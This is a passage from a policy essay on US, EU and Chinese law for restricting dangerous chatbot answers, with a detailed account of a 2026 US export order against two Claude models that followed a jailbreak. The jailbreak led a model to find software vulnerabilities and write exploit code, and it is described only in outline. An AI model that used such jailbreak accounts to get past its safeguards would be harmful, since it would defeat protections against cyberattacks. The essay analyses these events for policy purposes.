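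Salib would still give AI output some protection. Americans have an interest in hearing speakers who lack First Amendment rights, such as foreigners abroad, but he thinks the government can restrict access to such speakers for any "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason. If the output is instead a tool for producing speech, like a loudspeaker, courts would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important interest and fit it reasonably closely. Salib expects rules against deadly outputs to pass either test more easily than rules against false or bigoted ones.

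His argument is weakest on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights, but the addressees did, and even a reply card was too great a burden on their rights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on this right to receive information from any source.

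Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails, and that *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, protects such choices. By September he was working for NetChoice, the technology trade group that brought the case. The editorial argument seems less useful for weapons information, since the leading developers already train their models to refuse to provide it. A law requiring such refusals would change little for them, but it would override the choices of a developer who preferred an unrestricted model.

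The EFF, a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That is a good reason for courts to protect output in general, but they could still allow a narrow rule on weapons. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said "there's no extreme answer". In her view, only some of what developers do is expressive.

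### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The paper contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in which a Georgia court applied the ordinary rules for publishers.

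*Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Law360) reports on a pending case that comes closer to dangerous information. A woman alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims. Even if she wins, a ruling that lets victims claim damages afterwards would not necessarily let a government block answers in advance. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) draws a similar distinction, arguing that a regulation's purpose and its effect on speech are what matter.

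Minnesota has tried to restrict a tool directly, with a law that permits fines against companies that enable users to create fake nude images of real people. xAI sued to stop it. In September a federal judge let the state enforce the law while the case proceeds (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). Four weeks later an appeals court temporarily blocked it (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The temporary block does not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it shows that courts can stop a state from enforcing such a law for months, which is a long time in AI, even when the harm is obvious.

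### Facts, answers and models

A ban on publishing listed facts would be the hardest to defend. Mark and Scher say the same of a related idea, government classification of private AI research, which they call a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Commercial research might get less protection than academic work.

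Governments can restrict factual information with less legal risk by classifying their own research and attaching conditions to grants. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed controls on new virus data would therefore be easier to defend for federally funded scientists than for the privately funded scientists the proposal also covers.

The law on chatbot answers is unsettled, so a careful drafter would assume that courts would apply strict scrutiny. The rule would need a short list of restricted subjects, a way for legitimate users to get access, and evidence that a chatbot adds something dangerous beyond what a library offers. Litigants would cite the uplift trials, whose mixed results would help those challenging the rule.

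Identity checks are also a problem because readers have some right to receive information without asking permission. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. It reasoned that the state may keep such material from children, so the burden on adults was incidental. A government could use this precedent to defend checks on chatbot users only if it first established that it may keep weapons guidance from some adults.

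The First Amendment binds only the government, so it does not prevent a company from refusing requests or checking users on its own initiative. Existing private schemes are lawful for that reason, but officials who coerced a company into adopting one could violate the Constitution.

A rule about models has the best chance of surviving a legal challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licence requirement for releasing weights or offering access to a model, even if its output is protected speech, because a licensing process can include safeguards for developers. The Supreme Court set the standard for such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and prove that the film is unprotected, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly.

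Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle. Congress would have to grant the licensing power explicitly, and an agency might write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Mark and Scher favour such restrictions, and Scher works for MIRI, so a developer's lawyers would probably be less optimistic about the legal obstacles.

Lawyers could argue that an agency is indirectly censoring text if it withholds a model because of what the model would write. A compute threshold is less open to this objection, since a count of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on what anyone says. Compute is a poor guide to danger, but it may be the easiest trigger for restrictions to defend in court. The government could also use export controls, which already cover some software and data. It used them against two Claude models in June 2026.

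### The European Union and China

European law also protects speech but allows more restrictions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees freedom of expression and information, and permits limits that are set by law, necessary and proportionate. A 2021 regulation gives web hosts one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. Its definition of terrorist content includes instructions for making explosives or hazardous substances for terrorist purposes, but exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research. In 2012 the Dutch government used export rules to make Ron Fouchier get a licence before he could send his bird flu paper to *Science*. An EU law restricting AI answers would still have to be proportionate, but a court would not start by presuming it invalid.

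China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but its courts do not strike down laws for violating it. Rules in force since August 2023 hold providers of public AI services responsible for what their models produce. Under a technical standard from 2024, a provider needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The provider needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those.

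American drafters could learn from China's standard, which limits false refusals as well as dangerous answers. But most of the 31 risks it lists concern politics, discrimination, business conduct and personal rights. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model in SecureBio's tests, comes from a Chinese company. The model's permissiveness does not prove that DeepSeek broke the standard, which applies to services for the public in China and not to weights that people download elsewhere. But it suggests that a government can have broad legal power over what chatbots say and still leave dangerous biology largely unrestricted.

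## The June 2026 US order against two Claude models

In June 2026, the United States placed Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under an export order that lasted 18 days. This is the closest the country has come to treating an AI model as a controlled substance. The order concerned cyberattacks, not biological or chemical weapons. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

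On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice", and disobeying it carried criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and that night it switched off both models for everyone.

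### What changed in 18 days

The government never published the letter, but its wording is public because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The letter gave no reasons, so any account of the government's motive relies on what each side said afterwards.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit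 code.

Anthropic has publicly described one technical change, a newly trained classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced legitimate users too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

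The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

In a second letter, on 26 June, the government said that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with it on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became publicly available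 again the next day.

Neither side has said that the underlying model changed. The new classifier may have reassured officials about Fable 5, but it can't fully explain their decision, because they also allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to return. Anthropic's promises probably mattered too, though nobody outside the talks can tell how much. Vetted organisations that defend critical infrastructure got the less restricted model back several days before the public got the more restricted one, much as a hospital can hold drugs that a shop cannot.

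### The power to inform

Export controls usually work from a public list of goods, software and technology. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs them, can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that a public rule often follows.

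According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

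Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses a closed model such as Fable 5 never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the bureau control remote access, which suggests that House members thought the bureau lacked that power.

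Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against the government's likely reply that a foreign laboratory could use the answers to copy the model through distillation. The same rules don't count giving a foreigner a program's object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order had a plausible legal framework and separates three things the government might have been controlling. Model weights fit export law best, but a control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. The government was worried about the models' answers, which might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. Access to the running model, which the letter cut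 off, is the hardest to fit under the existing rules.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on them.

### The order beside a drug schedule

The nearest equivalent in drug law is temporary scheduling, the DEA's emergency procedure.

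| Step | Temporary scheduling of a drug | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Item controlled | A substance, whoever makes it | Two named models from one company |
| Threshold | An "imminent hazard to the public safety" | None stated |
| Evidence | Three statutory factors, with published grounds | None published |
| Notice | 30 days | None |
| Duration | Two years, with a possible third | "Until further notice" |
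| Licence | Registration, including for approved research | Individual application, by a procedure set out in the letter |
| Challenge | No court review of the temporary order | A customer's lawsuit |

The DEA's emergency power is also severe, and arguably harsher than the June order on court review, but it applies to a substance and therefore to everyone who makes it. The June order applied to only one manufacturer. If Anthropic is right that rival models could do what Fable 5 did, an attacker could have switched to another company's model after the shutdown. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, but the government could have tested it and published a rebuttal.

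Export law has a fairer tool for emergencies. Mayer Brown points out that once the bureau has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on the main list. Every developer would then know the threshold.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026), and when members pressed him about the analysis he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but the bureau doesn't need their approval to issue an is-informed letter, even one that bans two products worldwide.

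Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak's severity by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. These criteria are similar to the statutory factors for scheduling a drug. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The company is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so a government that adopted it would be letting the industry set the standard for judging jailbreaks of its own models.

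### The dispute over the order

Rozenshtein recounts the most detailed version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both sides showed officials a jailbreak that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The company refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

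Anthropic's statement doesn't mention any such request. In it, the company describes a narrow jailbreak that mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and complains that the government had given only verbal evidence. The company argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but that argument leaves open how serious this jailbreak was.

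Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the proposal).

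Some observers suspected that officials held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that officials meant to punish Anthropic, but because they had stated no standard, they could not easily show that they would have treated a competitor the same way.

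The libertarian Cato Institute published the sharpest criticism of the process. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it is less accountable than formal licensing, which he also opposes. An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside those talks knows what made its models too dangerous to sell or what made them safe again.

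Londoño also predicts that companies that skip the government's voluntary tests will face retaliation. The June case suggests that companies that cooperate can be restricted too, which is perhaps worse for developers. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and it received the order anyway. A statute could give cooperating developers some protection, for example by requiring new evidence before officials restrict a model that has passed their review.

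### Voluntary testing

The voluntary tests come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

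This scheme's threshold is secret. As with SecureBio's prompts, secrecy makes the test harder to game, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model is above the threshold. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at virology would not count as covered.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models, but Kessler's testimony made the scheme sound less voluntary. He told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. OpenAI had already delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 in June after a reported White House request. In August the White House met AI companies to discuss the testing framework, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

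### Bills in Congress

Two days after the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) highlights its provisions on transparency, audits and the federal override of state laws. The draft also covers subjects unrelated to weapons, such as workforce training.

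On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part about advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require covered developers to register, publish a plan for managing risk, report safety incidents and undergo yearly audits by government-licensed outside organisations. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53. A company that violated an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million.

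That would supply the written trigger that the June letter lacked. Officials would have had to say which harm they expected, although the argument over Fable 5 would have continued, since Sacks described a cyber weapon and Anthropic described routine defensive work. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the auditors' benchmark is whether safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is closer to the FDA's test for approving a medicine than to drug scheduling, although the main duties are ongoing rather than a requirement to get a licence for each model's release.

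A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the emergency power to the Homeland Security Department instead. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Neither emergency power could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

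Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate these models and proportionate remedies. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the lack of remedies by letting officials limit a model without suspending it. For example, they might order a developer to switch off one function or serve only verified users while it repairs a filter.

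In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Both bills appear to be pending as of December 2026, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The Commerce Department can send another is-informed letter without either bill.

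## Regulating uses instead of capabilities

The June order restricted two models because of their capabilities. A use-based rule would apply only when someone commits fraud with AI, builds it into a medical device or makes a weapon with its help.

### The argument from general-purpose tools

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, compares AI models to electric motors. Writing in Time in 2024 against California's SB 1047, he pointed out that a motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Because a motor's maker cannot guarantee that no customer will build a bomb with it, he argues that legislators should regulate the products that use motors rather than the motors themselves.

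*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, applies the comparison with motors to compute thresholds. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive the machinery in a laboratory that makes a bioweapon. Ng therefore wants rules for medical devices, biological products and weapons, with stricter rules for AI applications that reach more people. But the comparison omits the risk from dangerous information. Unlike a motor, an AI model can explain how to build a bomb, and a more capable model may explain it better.

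Howard, an AI researcher whose work influenced how developers train language models, argues that a model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it, because on its own it only turns one list of numbers into another. His later essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI*, adds that nobody can certify a released model as safe, because other people can quickly change it. His example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Other developers retrained it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, and the new version's answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state.

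In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones. A fraudulent email looks like any other email, because the harm is in the web page it links to, which the model never sees. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so developers could guarantee that a model never helped one only by making it refuse all bioengineering requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences, such as email scanners, where attackers use a model's output. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse images.

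A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts much of this but objects to the blanket conclusion, arguing that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the surrounding system. SecureBio tries to identify, in its top class of prompts, subjects so narrow that refusing to discuss them hinders science very little. If the class is well drawn, a model can refuse those prompts without any check on the user's identity.

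Matt Perault works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), he observes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer without setting rules for how to make hammers. Congress likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people responsible for what they did online. He thinks existing law already covers most AI-assisted wrongdoing, although prosecutors may need technical training. He also warns that rules on development would favour large companies over start-ups, which can't afford teams of lawyers.

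Perault's employer would gain from lighter rules, and so might Ng, who runs an AI investment fund, but their interests don't make the argument wrong. A more serious limitation is that Perault's main examples are fraud, civil rights violations and intimate images shared without consent. In such cases, courts can compensate the victims, at least in part, and stop the offender from doing it again, but neither remedy is much use after an epidemic.

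A related article in Fortune (May 2026) argues that a test before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that nobody has invented yet. It therefore recommends evaluating AI continuously in real use and regulating it as the law regulates driving or medicine. However, drivers and doctors need a licence before they start, so these examples also support some checks in advance.

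### Crimes, duties and damages

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) classifies methods of law enforcement by the type of sanction, who enforces the law and when they act. Timing matters most here, and the law can step in before a dangerous act, after the act but before any harm, or after the harm. Use-based regulation acts at all three stages, but it relies more on the last two than capability controls do.

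Criminal law covers a good deal of preparation. Under US federal law, a person who develops or possesses a toxin for use as a weapon, or attempts or conspires to do so, can go to prison for life. An attempt requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime. Knowingly possessing a toxin of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies is a separate offence, with a sentence of up to ten years. For that offence, prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder planned to hurt anyone.

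British law can apply earlier still. Collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or viewing it online, without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. This rule is use-based because it governs what people do, but it may deter an honest reader more than a chatbot's refusal would.

Other rules put duties on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system in their work. The best-known example, the EU AI Act, bans some uses outright, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. The bans took effect in February 2025, and a company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

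The Act classes other uses as high-risk and permits them under conditions. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

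Neither list covers a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so an attacker working alone at home has no duties under it. European legislators addressed weapons separately in the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that the Act's list of systemic risks includes lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even the law most closely associated with regulating uses therefore relies on a capability-based rule for mass harm.

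Developers of those models must also report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain and depends on a single definition. It notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. Regulators who plan to learn from misuse as it happens will need a clearer duty.

Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. In a typical negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. SB 1047 would have spelled out such a duty for AI developers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill covered harms involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and it would have let California's attorney general sue developers for damages.

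Howard opposes making developers liable for what other people do with their models. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), he argues that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could then afford to create general-purpose tools. Supporters of liability can answer that it lets a developer choose the cheapest effective safeguard without waiting for an agency's approval. But liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a company is worth $1 billion, a disaster that costs $1 trillion is no worse for it financially than one that costs $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger one.

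It also matters which company has the duty. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model of two firms that its author helped build. One firm develops a general-purpose AI model and the other adapts it for a particular market. Each decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

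The researchers found that a weak minimum for the second firm alone can make the final product less safe than no rule. A minimum is weak if it is no higher than the level the firms would have reached without regulation. The developer relies on the second firm to meet the minimum, and may cut its own investment by more than the second firm adds. Well-chosen minimums for both firms avoid this, and in some versions of the model they leave both firms better off.

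This work is theoretical and does not measure the effect of any real law, but the concern applies well to dangerous information. A company that turns a chatbot into a tutoring app for schools probably knows nothing about pathogens, so it depends on the developer's safeguards. A law that put the whole safety duty on the app company would assign it to the firm less able to carry it out.

### One toxin case under both regimes

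Suppose a man wants to poison the crowd at a public event. He asks a chatbot how to make a toxin, buys what he needs, makes it and takes it to the event. The table shows when American law would apply under each approach. The capability-based column assumes a statute that requires testing before release and restricts certain answers.

| Stage | Capability-based rule | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|
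| Before the model's release | The developer tests it and adds safeguards if it crosses the threshold | None |
| He asks for help | The provider refuses, or asks for a licence | Asking is not normally a crime |
| He buys materials and starts work | Applies only if he asks for more help | Attempt, if prosecutors can prove intent |
| He has the toxin | Applies only if he asks for more help | Possession, even without proof of a plan |
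| He uses it | Regulators can penalise a developer that broke the rules | Murder and weapons charges, and lawsuits by victims |

The capability-based rule puts the duty on the developer. The evidence is a classifier's label for the question and test results on how much the model helps people in general. Nobody has to know what this man intends, so the rule can take effect before he has done anything. But a toxicologist who asks the same question is also refused unless a licensing scheme exempts her.

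A use-based rule does not restrict legitimate users such as toxicologists. It places the duty on the person using the information, and prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. To prove an attempted crime, they need evidence of both what the person did and what the person meant to do. Conversations with the chatbot could be some of the best evidence of intent, if the company kept them and someone thought to look.

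Now suppose he runs an open-weight model on his own computer. The capability-based rule can work only before the developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of them after that. The criminal law still applies, although the police can no longer get records from a provider and may find the conversations only if they seize the computer. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, concludes that open models oblige governments to concentrate on the effects of misuse. The best practical argument for use-based law is that it still works after a dangerous model becomes free to download.

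### Punishment after mass harm

The main objection is that punishment comes too late. An attack with a contagious virus could kill people in many countries before anyone identified the attacker. The law also can't make the penalty fit the harm, because in many countries the most severe sentence is life in prison, whether the offender has killed ten people or a million.

The threat of prison also does little to deter someone who is willing to die. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and was the only person killed. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged another man they accused of supplying chemicals for the bomb, but they could not prosecute the bomber.

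Defenders of use-based law reply that an attacker has to prepare, that preparation is already a crime, and that the police can detect it. Sometimes they do, as in 2014, when a New York man named Cheng Le tried to buy ricin, a poison, from an undercover FBI agent posing as a seller on a hidden online market. No one was hurt. A jury convicted Le, and a judge sentenced him to 16 years.

Other attackers have prepared for years without being stopped. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s and killed people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. The police did not raid its headquarters until March 1995, two days after it released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

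AI could make detection either harder or easier. Le needed a seller, which gave the FBI its opportunity. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a poison has one less reason to contact other people who might report him. But if a company hosts the chatbot, the company has a record of his questions that no library would have kept. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is much easier to recognise from an account's history, which may contain hundreds of requests, than from each request as it arrives. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it.

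Such a duty would make the use-based approach much stronger, because the police could learn of a plan while the attacker was still buying equipment. But it would not cover people who run models at home, and it would mean monitoring everyone's conversations, which people who find content filters intrusive may not consider an improvement.

Ng would add that advice alone does not make a bioweapon. He also told the senators in 2023 to expect an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would be producing cheap new cures before a poor terrorist group could design a dangerous organism. That warning may be unreliable, because a new medicine has to pass years of safety trials that a weapon does not, and the weapon could easily come before the cures.

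The objection is stronger for some weapons than for others. A poison harms only the people it reaches, so catching nine poisoners out of ten prevents roughly nine-tenths of the harm, if the attacks are of similar size. With a contagious virus, the one attacker who escapes notice might cause more deaths than all the others would have. For that small class of threats, criminal law is necessary but is a poor first defence. Applying Anderljung and Hazell's test of whether later measures are enough leads to the same conclusion.

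### Where the two camps agree

In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an article in favour of regulating how people use AI instead of the models themselves. But for hazardous dual-use functions, the article proposed limiting access to licensed facilities and verified operators. This is a capability control, because the provider has to decide in advance which functions are hazardous, and an unlicensed person cannot use them even for a harmless purpose. A law based on the proposal would need the same schedule, threshold and licence as one modelled on drug law.

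Other advocates of use-based rules make similar exceptions. The first of the nine recommendations in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is to punish harmful uses. The third suggests that a federal office could test what models contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so that policymakers can manage capabilities "based on evidence, not headlines". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in September that governments should regulate products, not the underlying technology. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted developers to test products strictly in sealed laboratories before release. A chatbot is a product, so this is close to what supporters of testing before release want, although Huang did not say that a regulator should judge the results.

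Howard's proposed fix for SB 1047 would have kept a compute threshold, but he would have counted the computation behind all the models in a deployed system and applied the bill's safety duties to that system. ChatGPT is a deployed system by his definition, so OpenAI would have had to comply. He suggests that companies test such systems, let people appeal the systems' decisions, and monitor both questions and answers for problems. For closed chatbots, this would be close to regulating the answers themselves.

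Howard rejects any rule on releasing weights. He concedes that other developers could strip the safeguards from an open system, and says that regulation can only define what is legal, not control what people do. Supporters of capability controls think that defining what is legal is not enough for a model capable of helping with a mass-casualty weapon. The disagreement concerns a small number of models, and few people on either side want to control the release of every open model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies oppose such bans, although Anthropic's chief executive has called for mandatory testing of the most capable systems.

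In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Governor Gavin Newsom faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A year later he signed SB 53, which covers developers based on how much computation they use.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* offers another way to combine the two. She takes the danger of AI-assisted attacks seriously, but doubts that governments can keep a capability from spreading and worries about the powers they would need to try. She wants them to strengthen society's defences during "adaptation buffers", her term for the kind of delay that AISI calls preparation time. On this view, capability tests are useful even if no law restricts the models they flag.

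*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from LawAI, advises policymakers to decide first which harm they want to address. Much of the disagreement between the camps comes from skipping that step. Use-based rules suit a biased hiring program well, because it does harm in a particular workplace, where an employer can check its decisions and a court can order compensation. They are less suited to an AI system that helps someone make a pandemic virus, because the harm would occur far from any workplace that a regulator inspects, and perhaps all at once.

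### Regulating the company

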